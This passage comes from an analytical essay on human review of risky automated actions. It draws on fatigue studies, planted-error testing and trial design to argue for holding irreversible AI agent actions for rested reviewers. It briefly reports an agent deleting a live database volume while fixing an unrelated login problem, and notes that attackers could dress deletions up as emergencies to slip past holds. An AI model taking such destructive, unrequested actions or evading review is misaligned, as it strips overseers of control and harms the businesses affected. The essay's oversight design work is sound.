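For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of people reading mammograms, in which the readers' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. They gave their simulated expert that decline, and their method still did better than competing methods. The test images were colon slides, so only the shape of the decline came from real readers.

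The same two rates give a rough estimate of how many bad requests a reviewer would miss in a morning backlog. Suppose the queue holds 100 requests, 20 of which a careful reviewer should refuse. A reviewer who catches 78% of those misses about 4, and one who catches 66% misses about 7. If the bad requests are spread evenly through the queue and the rate falls steadily from 78% to 66%, the reviewer misses between 5 and 6.

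Splitting the queue between two reviewers helps less than one might expect. Each reads only 50 requests, so their attention declines less, but together they still miss 5. If both read the whole queue and either can refuse a request, they miss fewer than 2, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Colleagues often overlook the same things, so the real figure would be higher. Sorting the queue by possible harm takes less effort and lets the reviewer see the most dangerous requests while fresh.

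Better data on mammograms suggest that the decline may not be typical. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* covers 1,069,566 women and 360 specialist readers. Cancer detection did not change as readers examined up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes. The odds ratio for every five extra women was 0.998 (0.994 to 1.0008). Even at the bottom of that interval, a detection rate of 78% would fall only to about 76% after 100 women's mammograms, if the effect built up evenly.

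It is an important open question whether someone approving an agent's requests is more like these specialists or more like Anthropic's paid testers. At the testers' rates, a reviewer would miss about 17 of the 20 bad requests early in the queue and 19 late in it. The specialists had long training and knew that their whole job was to find cancer. A designer can recreate some of these conditions by giving the reviewer few requests, enough information to judge them and a clear duty to refuse bad ones.

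### Models that follow workload and not the hour

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe a program that learns how an expert's accuracy changes with a case's place in the sequence, without fixing the shape of the decline in advance. The program adjusts when it learns whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and over the working week. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the combined score rose from 0.792 with an ordinary method to 0.837. They had exaggerated the tiring to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital should not expect a gain of that size.

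They also replayed the real answers of three people who had each labelled 200 photographs. Their method beat the ordinary one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

Neither model accounts for the time of day. Zhang and colleagues reset the workload count to zero at the start of each session to represent a night's recovery. Their model therefore treats a reviewer who starts at 04:00 after 20 hours awake and one who starts at 09:00 after a good night's sleep as equally fresh. The program of Mou and colleagues might detect the difference, but only after someone had confirmed that the tired reviewer was making mistakes, and an irreversible action may already have done damage by then.

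Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The body clock is an unlikely cause because most people's alertness is still rising then, but accumulated work might explain the drop. If people reviewing held actions showed the same drop, they would refuse more harmless requests, which would delay work but destroy nothing.

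Both models also limit the program to deciding a case itself or passing it to the person. The program takes over more of the work when the person is tired, which suits a stream of images that need immediate answers. For a deletion at 02:00, a hold adds the option of waiting until the person has recovered, which neither group tested.

### Breaks, rotations and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The overseer practises the underlying work less, sees a flood of detail and gets used to agreeing. They propose three kinds of scheduling to counter this:

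- Enforced breaks, so that nobody reviews for too long at a stretch.
- Rotations, which move people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without.
- Shifts, which divide long-running or high-stakes oversight among several people.

None of these specifies a time of day. A team could follow all three and still have someone approving deletions at 04:00, so the hold needs its own rule about rest.

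They also propose a check that would catch tiredness whatever its cause. A company can plant known errors among the agent's requests and see whether the reviewer refuses them. If the reviewer misses some, the company can order a break, move the reviewer to other work or provide retraining. The planted requests must do nothing if someone approves them, like the fake commands in Anthropic's experiment. One morning would reveal little, because a queue of 16 has room for only one or two planted errors. Over 20 mornings with two planted errors each, a reviewer who catches 78% would be expected to refuse 31 of the 40 and one who catches 66% would refuse 26, a difference small enough to arise by luck.

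They also recommend grouping related actions so the reviewer can judge them together, and offering alternatives at important steps instead of a plain yes or no. For the shop, the reviewer would see one request to delete 1,200 accounts, with the reason and a sample of the records, and could choose to delete, archive or keep the accounts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that argues from earlier research and does not test these measures on people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the records to judge performance. A reviewer who fears that might refuse every action, which would also make the queue useless.

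### The case for holding

It is worth accepting some delay to avoid permanent harm, and the delay often costs very little. Suppose keeping the shop's old records for one more night costs £1 in storage, and deleting the wrong records would cost £50,000. Someone has to review the request either way, so the choice is between a review at 02:00 and one at 09:00. If a rested reviewer is five percentage points more likely to catch a bad request, waiting saves money on average as long as more than one request in 2,500 is bad. Nobody has measured this difference for this kind of work, but storage costs so little that even a one-point difference would justify waiting if more than one request in 500 were bad.

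A morning review also means the action happens during working hours, when problems are easier to repair, as with Amazon's daytime releases. And agents don't wake the on-call engineer at 03:00 to ask for permission.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired approvals could also affect later AI systems, because developers often train these systems on people's reactions to them. If a weary overseer approves requests without reading them, the approvals may count as successes, and later versions may produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

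### The case against, and some replies

Holding every automated action for a rested reviewer is unworkable because attacks and faults can happen at night. If an agent detects an intruder at 03:00 and can't respond until a reviewer arrives at 09:00, the intruder has six hours to copy the customer database. This is much less of a problem if the hold covers only irreversible actions, because most emergency measures, such as blocking a connection, are easy to reverse and would not be held.

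A second objection is that the hold moves the problem to 09:00, when a rested reviewer faces a long list of decisions and colleagues waiting for answers. The experiment with paid testers supports this, though the large mammogram study suggests that trained people who take breaks can maintain their performance. If the queue grows past what one person can read properly, the company should make more of the actions reversible or reduce what its agents may request. Adding reviewers costs more and, based on the figures above, helps less unless they read the same requests.

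I think the best objection to holding actions is that making them reversible may be better. If Railway's programming interface had already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, Crane could have restored the database within minutes of noticing, without a reviewer. Being able to undo an action also helps when a rested reviewer approves the wrong one. Abdelwahab says Railway aims to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast, with the point of no return as far as possible from a single click.

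With an undo period, a deletion becomes final unless somebody objects, whereas with a hold it doesn't happen unless somebody agrees. An undo period is better when mistakes are easy to notice, such as a missing live database. If an agent deletes tax records that nobody will open until next April, a hold is better because a 48-hour undo period will end before anyone notices. Some actions, such as publishing a customer's medical details, can't be undone. A company that must erase personal data by law also can't keep a spare copy indefinitely in case the deletion was a mistake.

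Automated checks present a harder challenge, because in Anthropic's experiment they did far better than people. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding reflexive human approval to a good automated check would have gained almost nothing.

A hold should give the reviewer a short queue of requests to read as a separate task, rather than a stream of requests in the middle of other work, which is what the testers saw. This might make people much better at catching dangerous actions, but that is a guess nobody has tested against the same automated check. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It makes sense to run the automated check first and show a person only the requests that pass, so that a rested reviewer doesn't have to read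 requests that software can already reject.

People turn off safeguards that annoy them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. People would probably turn off a hold on every action too, but a hold on 16 requests a night is more likely to stay on, particularly if it is built into the database system, where the agent's user can't switch it off.

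The case for holding an action is good when the action is permanent, rare and not urgent. The case for requiring a rested reviewer is weaker, because it relies on general sleep research and nobody has compared rested and tired people approving agents' actions. But when waiting has almost no downside, even a small benefit from rest justifies it.

### Actions that should never wait

A company should write down in advance which actions its software may take at any hour without approval. For most companies the list would include:

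- cutting off an intruder or cancelling a stolen password
- stopping a payment run that is sending money to the wrong accounts
- taking a page offline if it exposes customers' personal details
- rolling back a faulty release
- stopping the agent itself.

These actions stop harm that is still growing, and staff can reverse nearly all of them later. But cutting off a suspected intruder who turns out to be a nurse could leave a ward without its records, so the program should alert the person on call at the same moment, and that person should be able to restore access quickly. A few urgent actions are irreversible, such as setting off the sprinklers in a burning warehouse. Designers have to decide in advance how certain the program must be to take these actions, because there will be no time to ask a person.

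The list should name actions, not reasons. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume while fixing a login problem, and an exemption for "urgent repairs" could easily have covered the deletion. An attacker could also describe a deletion as an emergency to get it past the hold.

Many emergencies call for both reversible and irreversible actions, and the hold can apply to only the irreversible ones. If the shop's software detects an intruder on a server at 03:00, it disconnects the server at once and wakes the engineer on call, who checks that the intruder has no other way in. Wiping the server can wait, and it would destroy the evidence of what the intruder took and perhaps the only copy of the last few hours' orders, so the software queues that request for review at 09:00.

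## Testing whether a timing rule has reduced harm

If a team moves its risky work to the morning, or puts a hold on its software's deletions, a year without serious failures proves little, because such failures were probably rare before the rule as well. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trouble-free attempts gives the highest failure rate that fits the record. After 500 changes without a serious failure, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or one in 170. To test the rule, the team needs records from before it began, a fair comparison, and usually something more common than serious failures to count.

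### What to record

The records should cover every job of the chosen kind, including those that went well, because a failure rate needs both numbers.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Planned start and actual start | Finding jobs that slipped into the night |
| Hours each key person had been awake | Separating tiredness from other effects of the hour |
| Urgency, entered before anyone chooses the hour | Comparing similar jobs and spotting relabelling |
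| Outcome, by a definition that stays the same | Comparing one year with another |
| When trouble began and when someone noticed it | Measuring how long faults go undetected |
| Length of the wait and any harm during it | Working out the cost of delay |

Staff should record exact times, not just "day" or "night", so that the team can check whether its results depend on how it defines night. In the Stockholm study of brain surgery, the night effect was significant under only one of three definitions. The team should choose its definition before the rule starts, because it can easily fool itself if it chooses after seeing the results.

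Harm during the wait is the easiest item to miss. If a patient's appendix bursts at 05:00 and the surgeon operates at 09:00, the theatre log shows a daytime operation with a complication. The hospital should therefore start the clock at diagnosis. *Out-of-Hours Appendicectomy Is Associated With Earlier Theatre Access and Comparable Clinical Outcomes*, from a British hospital, measured waits this way and gives an average of 22.9 hours for patients who had surgery in working hours and 16.0 hours for those who had it out of hours, though that gap could be chance.

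Engineers should use the system's logs to determine when a fault began. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure at GitHub on 13 July 2020. The company began investigating at 04:06 UTC, but users reported nothing until they started work that morning. A company that relies on complaints would date such a fault hours too late, and would miss one that its engineers repaired before users started work.

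### Why failure counts by hour mislead

In the Swiss gallbladder study, death rates were almost the same after daytime surgery (0.56%) and night surgery (0.52%). About 12 times as many patients died after daytime surgery (59 versus five), mainly because only 8.4% of the operations took place at night.

Harm rates can also mislead when the mix of cases differs by time of day. In *Daytime variation of in-hospital mortality and low cardiac output syndrome*, which covers 16,534 heart operations on children, morning patients did worse than afternoon patients, but adjusting for case mix cut the odds ratio from 1.75 to 1.19.

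A timing rule can also change the day and night complication rates without changing any patient's outcome. Suppose a hospital does 200 night operations a year. Half are easy, with a 2% complication rate, and half are hard, with a 10% rate, so 12 patients have complications. It also does 800 daytime operations, and 32 of those patients (4%) have complications. A new rule moves the easy night cases to the daytime, where they do as well as before. The night rate rises from 6% to 10% and the daytime rate falls from 4% to 3.8%, but the same 44 patients have complications. The hospital should therefore compare the overall complication rate before and after the rule, counting everyone the rule could affect, whatever hour they had surgery.

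For automated systems, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the hazard per opportunity, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An agent that makes 160 deletions on Monday night and 16 on Tuesday night will probably make more bad ones on Monday, even if it is equally careful on both nights.

### How many operations a comparison takes

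The number needed in each group depends mainly on the gap the team wants to detect. With p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates, a standard approximation is:

number in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 combines two conventions. The test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time if the hour makes no difference, and it should detect a real gap 80% of the time (its "power"). For the Stockholm rates of 3.6% and 5.2%, the square bracket comes to 0.084 and the squared gap is 0.000256, so each group needs about 2,570 operations.

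A team that makes 500 changes a year at night, and at least as many similar ones by day, would need about five years to collect enough data for the comparison. If it makes only those 500 changes and moves half of them to the daytime to compare, it would need ten years. Extra daytime records would help, but even with an unlimited number the team would still need about 1,500 night changes.

Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. If the night rate were 4.4%, half as far above the daytime rate, each group would need about 9,400 operations. *We still need to operate at night!* (Faiz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2007) counted 521 emergency operations between 00:01 and 08:00 at a London teaching hospital from 1997 to 2004, or about 65 a year. At that pace, the hospital would take 40 years to collect 2,570. Even the Stockholm study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a raw gap of the size it found,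 so a single hospital that finds no difference has learned very little.

### Measures that give an answer sooner

Teams can learn faster by counting events that are more common than serious harm. A near miss is an error that could well have caused harm but did not, because somebody caught it or the patient was lucky. For *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) counted near misses together with errors that caused harm. Doctors followed trainee doctors around the clock in six American children's intensive care units, while nurses checked the charts. Together they recorded 2,991 serious errors by the trainees in 7,099 admissions, and reviewers who did not know which roster was in force classified each incident.

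Few hospitals can afford 72,000 hours of observation. Voluntary reports are cheaper, but staff report more when managers encourage them to. If a hospital launches its timing rule alongside a safety campaign, the number of reported near misses may rise even if fewer occur.

DORA, a research programme on software delivery, tracks the share of releases that cause failures, the time taken to recover, and the share of releases that are unplanned bug fixes. If 15% of night changes and 10% of daytime changes needed a rollback or an urgent fix, detecting the difference would take about 680 changes in each group. But rested engineers may roll back sooner, so more rollbacks could mean less harm. The rollback rate is therefore best read alongside the time to detection and the time to recovery.

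Time to detection is useful because every detected fault provides a measurement. But undetected faults have no detection time yet, so the newest records look better than they are. The team can reduce this problem by waiting a few months before analysing each batch.

A company can test the people who approve automated actions by planting errors for them to catch. To distinguish a catch rate of 78% from one of 66%, it needs about 216 planted errors under each arrangement. If it plants two each morning, testing each arrangement takes about five months.

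Airports have long used this method. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million images of weapons and other banned items that a European airport had projected onto X-rays of real bags. It took about 100 planted images per screener to tell better screeners from worse ones with moderate reliability, and between 159 and 324 to meet the paper's recommended standard for scores that have consequences for the screener. Screeners who scored well were also better at finding real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so a reviewer's score on planted errors will probably be higher than the share of real errors the reviewer catches. The scores also became less informative as the average detection rate approached 90%, because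 nearly everyone did well, so a company should keep replacing its easiest test cases.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people checked a coding agent's work, some of which had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. No timing rule had changed, so a company that began testing its reviewers on the day its rule started could mistake improvement from feedback for an effect of the rule. The catch rate also varied from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the company should assign planted cases to hours at random.

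Reviewers' own ratings of how well they are doing are unreliable. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Speed is also unreliable. Participants spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8 where they missed it), but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate.

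### Comparing work with and without the rule

The simplest design compares the year before a rule with the year after, but other things change too, so it is much more useful with a comparison site. After St. Paul's Hospital in Canada set up a dedicated service for emergency surgery, operations outside 08:00 to 16:00 fell from 72.6% to 60.0% of the total, and the average wait for surgery fell by 29 minutes, from 221 to 192. *Impact of an acute care surgery service on timeliness of care* reports that waits fell by 22 minutes over the same period at the Royal University Hospital, which had no such service. The new service may account for only the difference of seven minutes, which could easily be chance.

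An organisation with several sites can test the rule while introducing it in stages. In a stepped wedge trial, every site starts without the rule and the sites switch to it in random order (Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard, 2019, *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*). Ten hospitals might switch two at a time over five steps, with measurements before the first step and after each one. This design suits managers who have already decided to adopt the rule everywhere. Each site's period with the rule comes after its period without it, so the analysis has to adjust for time. Otherwise, an unrelated improvement during the trial would look like an effect of the rule. Every site also has to agree to take part before the trial starts.

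Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so trials that randomise whole hospitals usually need more patients than trials that randomise individuals. If each hospital contributes 200 patients and 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals, an ordinary hospital-randomised trial needs about three times as many. A stepped wedge trial needs fewer extra patients because it compares each hospital with itself, before and after it adopts the rule.

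Landrigan and colleagues ran a crossover trial in which each unit worked under both rosters for eight months, in random order. One roster included shifts of 24 hours or more and the other capped them at 16 hours. The trainees slept almost four hours more a week on the shorter shifts, but they made more serious errors (97.1 per 1,000 patient-days, against 79.0 on the long shifts). Each trainee also looked after more patients on the shorter shifts (8.8 on average, against 6.7). The increase in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this, so a rule that gives people more rest can do harm if it leaves too few of them on duty. However, the estimates varied too much with the method of adjustment to show how much the extra sleep helped.

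The fairest test is to randomly assign hours to individual jobs that can safely wait. An engineer first registers a change and its urgency, and a program then picks 02:00 or 10:00. The team should analyse each change by its assigned hour, even if it ran at another time. Otherwise, changes that were delayed because something was already going wrong would distort the comparison. With 500 such changes a year, the team could detect the rollback difference above in under three years.

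### Trials that randomised the hour of surgery

Hospitals have run a few trials of this kind, all small. In the hernia trial, the "night" operations began between 18:00 and 22:00, well before the circadian low, and the same surgeon did all of them. The 70 patients were enough to show a difference in a blood marker of inflammation, the trial's main purpose. The researchers left ten patients out of the analysis, including one who had an unexpected complication during surgery and whom a safety trial would have to include.

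*Effects of surgery start time on postoperative cortisol, inflammatory cytokines* randomly assigned 48 hip surgery patients to start anaesthesia at 08:00 or between 13:00 and 14:00. A computer generated the allocation order, and staff delivered each start time to the orthopaedic office in a sealed envelope, so nobody could steer an easier patient towards a preferred slot. Other hospitals could copy this method cheaply.

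Including the 88 heart patients in the one trial that Cochrane found, these three trials randomised about 200 people, but detecting the Stockholm gap would take more than 5,000. None tested surgery after midnight. The trial of delayed appendix removal did, but it ended early.

### Signs that a rule is failing

A team can spot some problems within weeks, long before it has enough data on outcomes.

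- **The queue keeps growing.** The age of the oldest waiting job is more revealing than the average wait, because a few neglected jobs can hide among many quick ones. For automated actions, the software may be the cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.
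- **More jobs become urgent.** If the urgent share rises soon after the rule starts, staff may be relabelling work to get around it. A manager can check how quickly the "urgent" jobs actually began. An operation that staff labelled urgent at 22:00 and began at 15:00 the next day could probably have gone on a planned list.
- **Daytime work runs into the evening.** Moving night jobs to a full morning list pushes other jobs later. Managers should track the share of all work done out of hours, since it can creep up over years. In Japan, *Trends, costs, and complications associated with after-hours surgery and unscheduled hospitalization* reports that spinal operations out of hours grew by 9.9% a year between 2010 and 2019, against 4.5% for those in working hours.
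- **Each person has more to do.** Patients per doctor, or requests per reviewer, should appear on the same chart as the errors.
- **Exceptions become routine.** If managers waive the rule every week for the same kind of job, either that job needs its own rule or someone is avoiding this one.

Before the rule starts, the team should agree on what would lead them to change or drop it, such as any patient waiting more than 36 hours for hip surgery, or the reviewer failing to clear the queue by noon on three days in a week. Once people have defended a rule for a year, they will find it much easier to explain away a bad month.
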